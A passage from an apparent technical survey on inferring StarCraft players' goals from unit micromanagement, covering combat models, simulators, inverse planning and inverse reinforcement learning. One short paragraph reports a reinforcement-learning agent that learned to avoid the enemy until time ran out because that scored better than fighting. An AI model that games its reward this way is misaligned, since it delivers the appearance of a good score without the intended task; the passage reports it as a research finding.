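The experienced players should also label some of the fights that were played under secret instructions, without knowing what the instructions were. This would show how often their judgements are correct. If they recognise "destroy" 90% of the time but "delay" only 50%, researchers should be cautious about their "delay" labels in professional battles.

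## Models of micromanagement

Moving marines away from zealots is evidence of a goal to escape only if players with that goal retreat more often than players with other goals. To infer goals, a researcher therefore needs a model of how a player would handle units when pursuing each goal. Such a model combines a control rule, which chooses the commands, with a forward model, which predicts their effects on the battle. The simplest models omit the control rule and describe each army by a single number, its size.

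### Lanchester's laws

In 1916, the engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the losses of two armies in battle. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, adapted them to Brood War. Suppose one army has *A* units, each destroying α enemies per second, and the other has *B* units, each destroying β. Lanchester's square law is

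d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*.

These equations keep α*A*² − β*B*² constant throughout the fight. If the armies start with *A*₀ and *B*₀ units and the first army wins, its number of survivors is

√(*A*₀² − (β/α)*B*₀²).

When 10 units fight 8 of equal strength, √(100 − 64) = 6 units of the larger army survive. The larger army destroys 8 units and loses only 4 because its advantage grows as the enemy's fire weakens.

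The square law applies to fights in which every unit can always fire at an enemy. Lanchester's linear law describes hand-to-hand fighting, where each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time and any extra soldiers have to wait. With 10 units against 8, it would leave 10 − 8 = 2 survivors. A general version keeps α*A*ⁿ − β*B*ⁿ constant, with *n* = 1 for the linear law and *n* = 2 for the square law. Stanescu and colleagues found that *n* ≈ 1.56 worked best in simulated Brood War battles, which would leave between four and five survivors.

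They also estimated each unit type's strength from past battles, separately for each player, so marines can be rated stronger for a player who controls them well. But these estimates could reflect a player's goals as well as skill. Marines that often fight only to delay an enemy will probably kill less than marines sent to destroy it, and so look weaker.

Lanchester's laws don't represent unit positions, so they can't model kiting or retreats. Stanescu and colleagues limit battles to 800 frames, about half a minute. They note that longer battles usually involve a stream of reinforcements or a player who keeps retreating, which they call difficult to model.

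### Predicting which units survive

The square law predicts how many units survive but not which ones. Uriarte and Ontañón developed three models that also predict the survivors in mixed armies:

- **TS-Lanchester²** applies the square law to each army's average damage and hit points. It then removes the dead units in an order set by a list of preferred targets.
- **Sustained** has both armies deal their starting damage until one is destroyed, as if dead units kept firing. It takes account of which units can hit aircraft and which can hit ground units.
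- **Decreasing** has each army attack one enemy at a time. Whenever a unit dies, the model reduces its army's damage and recalculates.

The models give different results for the same fight. Suppose that 10 units face 8, and every unit has 50 hit points and deals 10 damage per second:

| Model | Survivors | Length of the fight |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Lanchester² | 6 | 5.5 seconds |
| Sustained | 4, one of them wounded | 4.0 seconds |
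| Decreasing | 6, one of them wounded | 5.3 seconds |

All three models can represent a preference for killing tanks before marines, but not fleeing, kiting or luring, because their units cannot move.

### Learning damage and targets from replays

The models need to know how much damage each type of unit deals. Researchers can use the game's published figures or estimate the damage from replays. For the second method, Uriarte and Ontañón take each unit that died and divide its starting hit points and shields equally among all the enemies that could have attacked it. They also record the time since the previous death on the same side. After processing every battle, they calculate

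damage rate of type *i* against type *j* = total damage credited / total time credited.

For example, if eight marines kill a zealot with 150 total hit points and shields four seconds into a fight, each marine receives credit for 18.75 damage over four seconds, or about 4.7 per second. The rate reflects how players use marines as well as how hard marines hit. It also averages over players with different goals and gives a marine that never fired the same credit as the others.

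Uriarte and Ontañón use the order in which unit types first die to estimate which targets players prefer. If an army contains tanks, marines and workers, and they die in that order, tanks receive two points, marines one and workers none. They average these points over all battles to rank the unit types, with separate rankings for ground, air and mixed attackers.

The order in which units die is imperfect evidence of which targets a player preferred, since zealots may die first because they were in front. With StarCraft II datasets that record each unit's orders, a researcher can measure preference more directly by counting the targets that players chose in their commands and excluding those that units chose automatically.

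### Accuracy against SparCraft

Uriarte and Ontañón compared their models with SparCraft, a simulator that moves every unit individually. They used 4,558 fights from Brood War replays, and every fight ended with one army destroyed.

| Model | Correct winner, published damage | Correct winner, learned damage | Similarity of final armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Lanchester² | 94.5% | 91.3% | 0.917 |
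| Sustained | 94.1% | 91.1% | 0.911 |
| Decreasing | 93.8% | 92.2% | 0.912 |
| SparCraft with its best script | 88.0% | Not tested | 0.865 |

The last column uses published damage values and, for the first three models, learned target preferences. A perfect prediction would score 1. The formula in the paper compares only the number of survivors, but the scores change with the target preferences, so the actual calculation probably included the types of survivors too.

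The simple models were more accurate than SparCraft and at least 19 times faster. Uriarte and Ontañón suggest that SparCraft did worse because its scripts control units differently from people. Published damage values were better than learned ones for predicting the winner, so there is little reason to estimate weapon strength from replays when the game data provides it.

High accuracy in predicting a battle's winner is partly due to one-sided fights. In a 2012 study of Brood War armies, Synnaeve and Bessière looked separately at battles in which neither side was more than about 10% stronger. In those battles, a measure of each army's strength predicted the winner 61.7% of the time, and a model based on the mix of units did so 63.2% of the time.

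### StarCraft II battles without micromanagement

Helmke, Kreymer and Wiegand (2012), in *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2*, tested four simple models of combat on StarCraft II. They ran 12 match-ups between armies 10 times each in the game engine. Both armies received only an attack-move command. In the first model, randomly chosen units die in one-second rounds. Each later model adds one feature to the previous one.

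In one match-up, a Terran army won all ten battles against a Protoss army. The first model estimated the Terran army's chance of winning at 17%. Giving ranged units a free opening round raised this to 62%, and adding the bonus damage that some units deal to certain types of enemy raised it to 89%. Adding a rule that melee units die first raised it to 94%.

The fourth model was more detailed than the third but slightly less accurate overall. In a battle between larger Terran and Zerg armies, it gave the Terran army a 19% chance of winning, but the Terran army won nine times out of ten. Helmke and colleagues suggest that the models overrate zerglings, small Zerg melee units, because only a few can reach a tight group of marines at once. Ten battles are also too few to measure the army's true chance of winning precisely, since nine wins are compatible with anything from about 55% to nearly 100%.

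Deep learning can take more of the situation into account. In *BattleNet*, Lee, Kim and Ahn trained a network on simulated StarCraft II battles to predict the result from the armies and the terrain, with 89.7% accuracy. They also used deep learning to choose armies, in *Predicting Combat Outcomes and Optimizing Armies in StarCraft II by Deep Learning* (2021).

Predictors like these help a player decide whether to attack, and ignoring how individuals play can help with that. *Predicting Army Combat Outcomes in StarCraft*, a 2013 study of Brood War, used simulated battles to reduce the influence of player skill. A study of goals has to account for how individuals play, because it is about what they choose to do.

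### SparCraft and scripted units

Models of single units can represent those choices. SparCraft, which Churchill and Buro, in *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft*, built for Brood War, tracks each unit's position, hit points and the earliest time it can next move or attack. It leaves out fog of war, acceleration, spellcasters, transports and collisions between units. Scripts choose the units' actions:

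- **Attack closest:** fire at the nearest enemy in range, wait while reloading, and approach if no enemy is in range.
- **Attack weakest:** do the same, but choose the enemy in range with the fewest hit points.
- **Attack value:** choose the enemy with the most damage per hit point.
- **Kiter:** attack the closest enemy, but move away while reloading.
- **No overkill:** ignore enemies that other units' shots will already kill. This rule can be added to the other scripts.

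Scripts are easy to understand, but each one follows the same rule however the battle is going. For example, a unit scripted to attack the closest enemy never retreats, and a kiting unit shoots whenever it can.

Churchill and Buro's search method allows more variety by giving units different scripts. It starts with one script for the whole army, then goes through the units one by one, simulates the battle with each available script, and keeps whichever works best, which normally means the one most likely to win. A researcher could instead score each simulation by how many marines survive, to predict what a player who wants them to escape would do. The method would need extra scripts, such as running to a bunker, because none of the scripts above makes units leave a fight.

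### When the simulator is wrong

Searching for the best action works only if the simulator is accurate. *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios* (Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve, 2017) compares the same scripts in the SparCraft simulator and in Brood War, with 1,000 battles for each combination of script and scenario. When 15 marines faced 16, a kiting script won every battle in SparCraft but scored 1% in Brood War, counting a draw as half a win.

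The difference came from collisions. In SparCraft, wounded marines could retreat through their own ranks, while in Brood War they bumped into each other. Wraiths, which are aircraft and don't collide, scored 88% in Brood War with the same kiting script, even though they were outnumbered 17 to 15.

This kind of error would also affect the goals a model infers. A model based on SparCraft would predict that 15 marines will kite if their player wants to destroy the enemy. If the player sensibly had them stand and shoot, the model might infer a different goal.

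Small settings can also affect results. SparCraft makes units wait a few frames between moving and attacking, to account for the time they take to turn. Changing this delay from 6 to 8 frames changed the search method's score by 0.32 in battles between two groups of five marines, but made no noticeable difference in the other scenarios. With no delay, Dragoons (ranged Protoss units) tried to kite for the whole battle and dealt much less damage.

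### Attraction, repulsion and Bayesian units

Another approach, called potential fields, gives each point on the map a value. Targets and destinations attract a unit, danger repels it, and the unit moves towards the best nearby point. A unit will kite if enemies attract it when it is ready to fire and repel it while it reloads. Different goals can have different strengths of attraction and repulsion. But a unit can get stuck where the forces balance, and a field based only on the present can't produce a planned lure.

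Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for RTS Units Control applied to StarCraft*, turned these influences into probabilities for Brood War units. Each unit considers 24 directions as well as staying where it is. For direction *i*, the model calculates

P(Dirᵢ | inputs) ∝ P(Dirᵢ) P(Objᵢ | Dirᵢ) P(Dmgᵢ | Dirᵢ) P(Aᵢ | Dirᵢ) P(Eᵢ | Dirᵢ) P(Occᵢ | Dirᵢ).

Obj is how well the direction leads towards the unit's objective, and Dmg is the damage the unit could take there. A and E are the presence of allies and enemies, and Occ is whether terrain or a building blocks the way. Suppose the path to a ramp scores 0.8 for the objective but 0.1 for damage, and a detour scores 0.2 and 0.6. If the other terms are equal, the detour is better, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 is higher than 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

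Two versions of the model controlled equal groups of Dragoons in battles against each other. One always moved its units in the most probable direction, and the other picked directions at random according to the probabilities. The random version won 76% of battles with 12 units a side. With 36 a side, the version that always used the most probable direction won only 3%, because its units all headed for the same places and collided.

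This model suits goal inference better than the scripts do, because the objective is one of its inputs. But Synnaeve and Bessière set most of the probabilities by hand, so their results show that the units fight well but don't show that they move as a person would move them. The units also decide separately, so a coordinated trap has to come from a higher-level planner. In a fight, they always fire if they are ready and have a target in range, so they can't pass up a safe shot. Passing up safe shots is the behaviour that would best distinguish fleeing marines from kiting ones.

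### Learning control from people and rewards

Researchers can learn the rules from examples instead of setting them by hand. In *Learning Micro-Management Skills in RTS Games by Imitating Experts*, Young and Hawes (2014) described Brood War positions by rough spatial relations, such as the sector and distance ring an enemy is in. In one recording of a kiting unit, this reduced 7,072 distinct situations to 116, and 1,116 distinct moves to 24. They then trained a decision tree to choose an action in each situation.

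Researchers trained some agents on play by programs they had written, and others on play by five people with little StarCraft experience. Each source provided 150 attempts at each of three tasks.

| Task and measure | Program | Agent that learned from it | People | Agent that learned from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiting with one unit: average kills | 20 | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Two Dragoons against three Zerg units: wins | 96% | 92% | 67% | 58% |
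| A series of harder fights: average kills | 42 | 32 | 19 | 16 |

Young and Hawes found that the agents copied their teachers' mistakes. Copying mistakes is a drawback in an artificial player but useful in a model of a person. However, similar scores don't prove that an agent moved like its teacher, and rough distances may not show whether a marine stepped just out of a zealot's reach or stopped just inside it.

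A researcher can also train an agent with a reward that represents a goal. Prins (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Micro Battles in StarCraft 2*, trained an agent on DefeatRoaches, a mini-game in which marines fight roaches. In about half of the test runs, the agent learned to keep its marines away from the roaches until time ran out. Losing all nine marines without a kill scored −9, while staying away scored 0. The reward was mainly for kills, but the agent behaved like a player who only wanted the marines to survive. The successful agent focused its fire well but didn't learn to pull back marines that were about to die.

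### Testing a model before inferring goals

Predicting who wins a fight is a poor test of a model of a player's behaviour, because the relative strength of the armies usually decides the outcome. In Uriarte and Ontañón's comparison, SparCraft predicted the winner 88.0% of the time with a script that attacked the closest enemy and 84.7% with one that kited, although the two scripts look completely different on screen. A formula that adds up each unit's damage multiplied by the square root of its hit points, without simulation, predicted the winner 93.2% of the time.

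Target preferences learned from players barely improved TS-Lanchester²'s predictions of which units would survive. It scored 0.917 for the similarity of the final armies with learned preferences and 0.915 with randomly chosen targets. The learned preferences did help in fights where both armies had several types of unit.

A better test checks the forward model and the control rule separately. To check the forward model, a researcher can give it the commands from a recorded battle and see whether the same units die at about the same times. The StarCraft II engine is the safest forward model because outsiders can't copy it exactly. In *simulating starcraft p1*, a blog post about building a StarCraft II simulator, walnut356 explains that the source code isn't available and that it's unknown how the engine applies the game speed.

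To check the control rule, the researcher can start from recorded positions in matches that the model hasn't seen, preferably with new players, and predict the next second or two. Three comparisons are useful:

- **Targets:** how often the model predicts which enemy each unit attacks, and how much probability it gives to the actual target.
- **Movements:** how far each unit's predicted position is from its real one, and whether the model predicts when it turns back.
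- **Losses:** which units die, and when.

The model should also outperform one that only copies the game's automatic behaviour. If 900 of 1,000 attacks follow automatic targeting, the copying model will be 90% accurate but miss all 100 attacks in which the player chose a different target. Researchers should report accuracy on those 100 separately. They also need to observe the automatic behaviour in the engine, because published descriptions differ. Helmke and colleagues report that StarCraft II units attack the closest enemy by default, while Churchill and Buro say the default target appears to be the weakest enemy in range.

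The last check uses fights in which the researchers assigned the goal. When a player was told to escape, the model should predict the movements better given "escape" than given "destroy" or "delay". If two goals lead to the same predictions, the model can't distinguish them, even if it predicts every battle's winner correctly.

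## Inferring goals by reversing a model of play

A model of micromanagement predicts what a player with a given goal will do. Inverse planning uses the same model in reverse, starting from the player's actions and inferring which goal would make those actions sensible. When the marines retreat from the zealots, for example, a researcher compares how likely that move would be if the player wanted the marines to survive with how likely it would be if the player wanted the zealots dead.

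### From actions to goals

Write *g* for a goal, *s*ₜ for the state of the battle at step *t*, and *a*ₜ for what the player does then. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after *t* actions:

P(*g* | actions) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*) × … × P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *g*).

The prior, P(*g*), is the goal's probability before the player has done anything. Each later term is the probability that a player with that goal takes a particular action. The sign ∝ means the results must still be divided by their total so that they sum to 1. Multiplying the terms assumes that the goal stays the same throughout and that each action depends only on the goal and the current state.

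The probability of an action usually comes from the softmax rule:

P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *b*)), with the sum taken over every available action *b*.

*Q* is the value of an action to a player with goal *g*. It is the action's immediate reward plus the future reward expected if the player continues to play well. Calculating it requires a forward model, because the value of stepping back, for example, depends on what the zealots do next.

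β sets how reliably the player chooses the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the player almost always takes the best one. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the player takes it about 2.7 times as often at β = 1, 7.4 times as often at β = 2, and 148 times as often at β = 5. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so researchers have to fix the scale of the values before they can treat β as a measure of skill.

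### Fight or retreat

Suppose the player controlling the marines wants either to fight or to retreat, each with a prior probability of one half, and β is 2. At each step the marines can advance, hold their ground or withdraw.

| Action | Value if fighting | Probability if fighting | Value if retreating | Probability if retreating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
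| Withdraw | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.67 |

The marines withdraw twice and then advance. The probability of this sequence is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.67 ≈ 0.005 for a player who wants to fight and 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.09 ≈ 0.040 for one who wants to retreat. The model gives retreat a probability of 0.88.

Now suppose the marines were reloading during the first two steps. A player who wants to kill zealots should back away while the marines can't fire, so withdrawing is then worth 1 to a fighter and advancing is worth 0. The probability of the sequence under "fight" rises to 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.29, while under "retreat" it is still 0.040. The model now gives "fight" a probability of 0.88. Both kinds of player would have withdrawn while reloading, so those two steps no longer favour either goal, and the inference depends on the advance.

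Both calculations use the same movements, priors and β. Leaving out reloading is enough to reverse the answer, and the wrong answer gets as high a probability as the right one did. Assuming a more skilful player makes the error worse. At β = 5, the model that ignores reloading gives retreat a probability of over 0.99.

Researchers can guard against this in two ways, provided someone has thought of kiting. First, they can check how well each model predicts the actions, averaging over the goals. The model that includes reloading makes this sequence 7.4 times more probable, which is a reason to prefer it even when nobody knows the true goal. Second, if they aren't sure whether a player kites, they can average over both possibilities. If half of all players who want to fight withdraw while reloading and half don't, the probability that the player wants to fight is 0.79.

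### Using the cost of plans

Existing work on goal recognition in StarCraft mostly compares the costs of plans instead of calculating softmax probabilities. The principle is similar, because an action that would be a long detour on the way to a goal is evidence that the player isn't pursuing that goal.

Lorthioir tested this on Brood War by trying to infer a Protoss player's opening strategy, such as a quick attack with invisible soldiers called Dark Templar. The program first works out an efficient plan for each strategy. When it observes a building or unit that a plan doesn't include, it recalculates the plan to include it. It discards a strategy if the new plan takes too much more time, gas and minerals than the original, and picks the remaining strategy with the smallest difference.

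From 4,880 replays, Lorthioir selected 2,000 with a better balance of strategies and labelled them using rules about which buildings and units appeared first. The tests hid a share of the player's actions and revealed the rest in two or three batches, as if a scout had visited. This table compares one version of the program with two standard classifiers that learn from labelled replays:

| Opponent | Actions hidden | Planning | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
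|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 20% | 49% | 54% | 38% |
| Terran | 80% | 35% | 31% | 22% |
| Zerg | 20% | 37% | 60% | 77% |
| Zerg | 80% | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| Protoss | 20% | 31% | 50% | 49% |
| Protoss | 80% | 52% | 36% | 40% |

Against Protoss opponents, the planning program became more accurate as more actions were hidden. Lorthioir attributes this partly to "parasite" actions, which players take in reaction to the opponent rather than as part of their strategy. The program treated these actions as part of the player's plan, and sometimes discarded the correct strategy because of them. Hiding more actions removed some of these misleading ones.

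Battles would be harder for this program, since a large share of the actions in a fight are reactions. A softmax model handles an occasional odd action better, because such an action lowers a goal's probability without ruling the goal out. It would still make errors if it treated every reaction as part of the plan. The program was also slow for combat, taking about seven seconds of computing per game, roughly the length of an average fight in Uriarte and Ontañón's selection, though this wouldn't matter for analysing replays.

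Pozanco, Blanco and colleagues use a faster method in *Counterplanning in Real-Time Strategy Games through Goal Recognition*. After each action, their program estimates how much closer the opponent has come to each possible goal. If two goals are each six steps away and the opponent's move leaves them five and seven steps away, the program rates the nearer goal as more likely. It then looks for landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet, and tries to block one.

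The researchers tested the program on five StarCraft mini-games with one unit on each side, no fog of war, and two or three possible goals. It identified the right goal in all five. In four, it needed to see less than 3% of the opponent's plan and stopped the opponent. In the fifth, a maze, it needed to see 79.5% because the routes to different goals overlapped for so long, and by then it was too late to block the opponent.

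The early successes depended a lot on how the games were designed. In one, the opponent wanted to train one of two kinds of soldier, and both required the same barracks, so the program could attack the barracks without knowing which one the opponent wanted. The program also assumes an attack always kills and the opponent never changes plans. Because it infers goals from the latest action alone, it would classify the kiting marines as retreating, retreating again and then fighting.

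### Inferring a reward

Inverse planning usually chooses from a list of goals, while inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function, which can also show how a player trades one outcome against another. According to *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018), the method assumes that a reward function exists and that the player acts to maximise the total reward. Lin and colleagues suggest applying it to StarCraft replays because a win or loss at the end gives little guidance about any one action. They expect this to be difficult because the game has an enormous number of states and actions and players see only part of the map.

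One difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a player with eight marines has three options, with these results:

| Choice | Zealots killed | Marines lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stand and shoot | 4 | 4 |
| Kite | 3 | 1 |
| Flee | 0 | 0 |

The player always kites. Let *c* be the number of dead zealots that would make up for losing one marine. Kiting is then worth 3 − *c*, standing is worth 4 − 4*c*, and fleeing is worth 0. Kiting is the best choice whenever *c* is between 1/3 and 3, so the player might value a marine at half a zealot or at two and a half.

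Other rewards also fit this behavior. A player who enjoyed kiting would behave the same way, and if every outcome had a reward of zero, all three choices would be equally good. Observing the player in different situations can narrow the range of possible rewards. If kiting would kill three zealots but lose two marines, and the player flees, then 3 − 2*c* must be below zero, so *c* is greater than 1.5.

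Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses how often a player makes each choice. It looks for a probability distribution over the choices that reproduces the average results in the data, here the zealots killed and marines lost. Many distributions may do this, and the method takes the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so assumes the least beyond those averages. When each choice has a certain result, the answer has the form

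P(choice) ∝ exp(*w*₁ × zealots killed − *w*₂ × marines lost).

This is the softmax rule again, with β absorbed into the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Suppose the player kites in 80% of these fights, stands in 10% and flees in 10%. The player then kills 2.8 zealots and loses 1.2 marines per fight on average, and the weights that reproduce these averages are both about 1.04. Under this method, the equal weights mean that the player values a marine and a zealot equally.

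That precision comes from assuming that players depart from their best choice in the way the softmax rule describes. If some of the players who stood and shot were looking at another part of the map, the method will underestimate how much they value their marines. An inaccurate forward model would also make the weights wrong.

### Inverse reinforcement learning in StarCraft II

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, tried inverse reinforcement learning in a SMAC battle where two allied units fought one stronger enemy. One ally, the expert, had the true reward and the best strategy for winning. The other, the learner, had to infer the expert's reward while fighting alongside it. The researchers made the expert an ally because SMAC doesn't reveal the enemy's state or actions.

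The learner repeats two steps. First, it adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward by comparing the recorded fights with the fights its current estimate predicts. In the marine example, if more marines died in the predicted fights than in the recorded ones, the learner would raise the penalty for losing a marine. It then adjusts its own behaviour to earn more reward and collects new fights.

The resulting pair earned an average reward of 18.87, compared with 19.01 for agents trained with the true rewards. A method that learned from demonstrations collected in advance and did not account for how the agents affected each other earned 17.56.

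This shows that the learner's estimate was good enough to produce effective teamwork, but the estimate may not have matched the expert's reward. The researchers measured the reward earned and the share of battles won, and different reward functions can lead to equally good play. The learner could also influence the expert and see what happened. A researcher with a professional replay can fit a reward to the recorded actions but can't test it by making the marines do something else.

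### Goals that change

Players often change their goals during a fight, and a model can allow for this with a small probability of switching at each step. In the original fight-or-retreat model, without reloading, adding a 10% chance of a switch between steps raises the probability that the player now wants to fight, after two withdrawals and an advance, from 0.12 to 0.51.

This is closer to the truth if the player was kiting, but for the wrong reason. The model treats the advance as a possible change of mind, so over a longer fight it would describe a kiting player as someone who repeatedly decides to flee and then reverses the decision. If the inferred goals switch in time with the weapon's cooldown, the researcher should first suspect that the model is mistaking micromanagement for changes of goal.

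Players do sometimes change strategy during a game. *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making* tracks which of several strategies best explains a monkey's moves at each point in a game. In one example, the monkey collected nearby pellets until the ghosts came close, went for an energizer, and then hunted the ghosts. The model matched 94% of the moves in that stretch of play. These changes follow visible events in the game, which makes them more believable than switches at random moments.

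*Latent goal models for dynamic strategic interaction* (Iqbal, Yin and colleagues, 2019) studied goals that can change many times a second. Pairs of monkeys played a penalty-shot video game in which the shooter tried to move a puck past a bar that the goalie moved up and down. The data covered 59,884 trials in 120 sessions.

In their model, a goal is a point on the screen that a player wants to reach at that moment. It has two parts:

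1. A neural network takes the positions and speeds of the puck and the bar, and produces a probability distribution over each player's next goal. The model favours goals close to the previous one, so that they don't jump around without reason.
2. A controller turns the distance between the player's position and the goal into a movement of the joystick.

To test the inferred goals, the researchers used them to predict how high on the screen the puck would finish. About half a second into a trial, the shooter's goal became a better predictor than the puck's velocity. It was also better than the shooter's gaze until the last 0.3 seconds. The positions and velocities of both players predicted the end point better than the goal alone, but adding the goal improved the prediction further.

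This design separates what a player wants from how the player moves, as the kiting example requires. For marines, the controller would have to include weapon cooldowns, collisions and orders to groups. The goals, however, are only momentary destinations. In *A Goal-Based Movement Model for Continuous Multi-Agent Tasks*, Iqbal and Pearson (2017) trained an earlier version of the model on about 7,000 rounds. It generated feints in which the puck started upwards and then went down. At the start of such a feint, the inferred goal would be near the top of the screen, although the shooter aimed to score at the bottom.

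Iqbal and colleagues also found that the joystick movements alone didn't determine the goals, because different controllers could produce the same movements from different goals. They therefore began training with a simple controller that moves straight towards the goal. When a monkey pushed the joystick as far as it would go, any sufficiently distant point in that direction fitted equally well, so they had to penalise goals far off the screen.

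The second problem would be worse in StarCraft II, where most units move at a constant speed. Marines walk to a nearby ramp just as fast as they walk to a base across the map, so a model can't use their speed to infer how far they intend to go. It has to rely on their turns, their stops and what they walk past.

### Many units under one player

Samvelyan and colleagues compare a StarCraft player to a puppeteer who controls individual units centrally. A model that infers a separate goal for each marine would miss this central control. If one marine steps forward to draw fire while seven escape, the model might assign the first marine the goal of fighting and the other seven the goal of surviving.

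The alternative is to plan for the whole army, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of units. Eight marines with three actions each have 3⁸ = 6,561 joint actions at every step. Researchers can reduce this number by limiting the plan to a few manoeuvres, such as "kite together" or "one unit holds while the rest withdraw", but the manoeuvres they leave out are another possible source of error.

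It may also be unclear which units belong to the same manoeuvre. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem, using a form of inverse planning to infer who is cooperating with whom. In its model, agents on the same team plan as if one mind controlled them all to maximise their total reward. Agents outside the team plan for themselves, taking the others' expected behaviour into account. The model then uses Bayes' rule to compare the possible teams.

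The researchers tested the model on nine scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag took at least two hunters, who shared 20 points. Thirty-seven people watched the same scenes a few moves at a time and judged which hunters were working together.

The model's answers were close to people's, and both could often judge from a single move. In one scene, a hunter seemed to be following another towards a stag, then turned back for a hare, and both the people and the model reversed their judgement. People were generally less certain than the model. In a second experiment, people predicted the hunters' next moves, and their predictions correlated with the model's at above 0.7.

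In StarCraft II, a researcher already knows which player owns each unit, so the same calculation could instead compare two explanations of a battle, for example that the marines and a distant transport are part of one plan, or that they are doing separate jobs. If the marines hold a bad position until the transport has unloaded, the single plan becomes more likely. But the hunters in Shum and colleagues' study could see everything, unlike StarCraft II players. Shum and colleagues also say that the computation scales poorly with the number of agents, and a battle can involve dozens of units.

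### What the player expects and believes

The value of a move often depends on what the enemy will do. For example, luring zealots towards siege tanks works only if the zealots follow. To infer that a player is setting this trap, a model needs to estimate whether the player expected the zealots to follow, which may differ from what the zealots actually did.

One approach, level-*K* reasoning, limits how many steps players reason about each other. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, and so on. A lure makes sense for a level-1 Terran player who thinks the zealots will attack the nearest marine. If the Protoss player expects the trap and holds the zealots back, the lure fails, but it was still the Terran player's plan.

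Misjudging an opponent's goal can also make the opponent look weaker than it is. Mao and colleagues tested their method on a simple deception game in which two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target and try to keep an adversary from reaching it. When all sides had the true rewards, the cooperating agents scored 5.03 and the adversary scored −18.91. With rewards learned from fixed demonstrations, the cooperating agents scored 13.09 and the adversary −22.19. The method had probably learned the adversary's reward poorly, so the cooperating agents faced a weaker opponent than the real one.

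A player's hidden beliefs also affect the inference. For example, the player who retreated from two zealots did not know that four others had gone home. Using the fight-or-retreat probabilities, a model that assumes the player did know gives 0.88 to the goal of saving the marines. Suppose instead that there is an even chance the player feared an ambush, in which case a player who wanted to destroy the zealots would also retreat with probability 0.67. The probability of retreating under "destroy" then rises from 0.09 to 0.38, and the probability of "save the marines" falls to 0.64.

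In general, the model calculates the probability of the player's actions given each goal and each belief the player might have had, then averages over the beliefs for each goal. The number of combinations grows quickly when beliefs change during the fight or include what the opponent believes.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps this manageable by using a language model to propose a few plausible beliefs and goals and estimate the probabilities that connect them to the actions. The system starts with as few hidden variables as possible and adds beliefs or earlier events only if its answer is too uncertain.

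Across five sets of questions about what people want and believe, AutoToM answered 81% correctly. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it was built on, scored 63% on its own. A version of AutoToM whose variables the researchers specified by hand scored 83%. GPT-4o is now old, so the advantage over current models may be smaller. The questions came as text, or as video that the researchers had converted to text. A battle would first have to be described in text, and if the description said "the marines flee" when they were kiting, the language model would start with the wrong goal.

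### Where inverse planning and people disagree

Inverse planning began partly as an account of how people understand one another, but its inferences can differ from people's in complicated situations. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) give the example of a robot collecting parts for a key to one of two doors. The robot's route so far is compatible with the orange door, but it could have collected the orange parts by a shorter route. Full inverse planning therefore favours the green door, while people who haven't noticed the shorter route may well choose orange.

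To test this, they showed 47 adults nine tasks in which an agent walked around a grid collecting parts for an unknown product. Participants saw part of its path and rated four possible products. Their ratings correlated at 0.765 with the answers from full inverse planning and at 0.916 with those from an alternative model, which gives more weight to plans that are easy to predict from the path so far.

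Full inverse planning matched people least well when the agent still had several types of part to collect, and so had many possible routes. For a few participants, however, it was the better match. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the two models disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary situations.

A model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong, because the experiment measured what observers thought, not whether they were right. In a battle, the model's accuracy depends partly on whether the player planned as thoroughly as the model does. If marines take a long route towards a group of workers and pass a shorter one on the way, full inverse planning would count this as evidence against a raid. But if the player had overlooked the shorter route, an observer who also overlooked it would be more likely to infer the right goal. Lowering β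 doesn't solve this, because it makes all inferior actions more likely according to their value, whereas players tend to overlook the same complicated plans each time.

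## Predicting intent with models trained on replays

Inverse planning needs a researcher to specify how a sensible player would pursue each goal. A model trained on replays instead learns to predict whatever the training data pairs with a situation or a series of movements, such as the player's next order or a label for their strategy. It can learn from replays that marines should step back while they reload, so nobody has to specify this. But its predictions only identify a goal if someone has labelled goals in the data or interprets the outputs afterwards.

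| Method | Input | Output | Is the output a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The current situation, sometimes with earlier ones | A probability for each possible order | No, it is a forecast |
| Classification | Movements or production so far | A probability for each label | Only if the labels are goals |
| Pattern mining | Many recorded sequences of actions | Sequences that recur | No, a person has to interpret them |
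| Hidden-state model | What scouts have seen so far | Probabilities for unnamed states, and for what the player has or will build | No, it is a forecast plus a state that a person has to interpret |
| Learned player summary | One player's situations and actions so far | A list of numbers that improves forecasts for that player | No, it can mix aims with habits and skill |

### Copying a player's decisions in a fight

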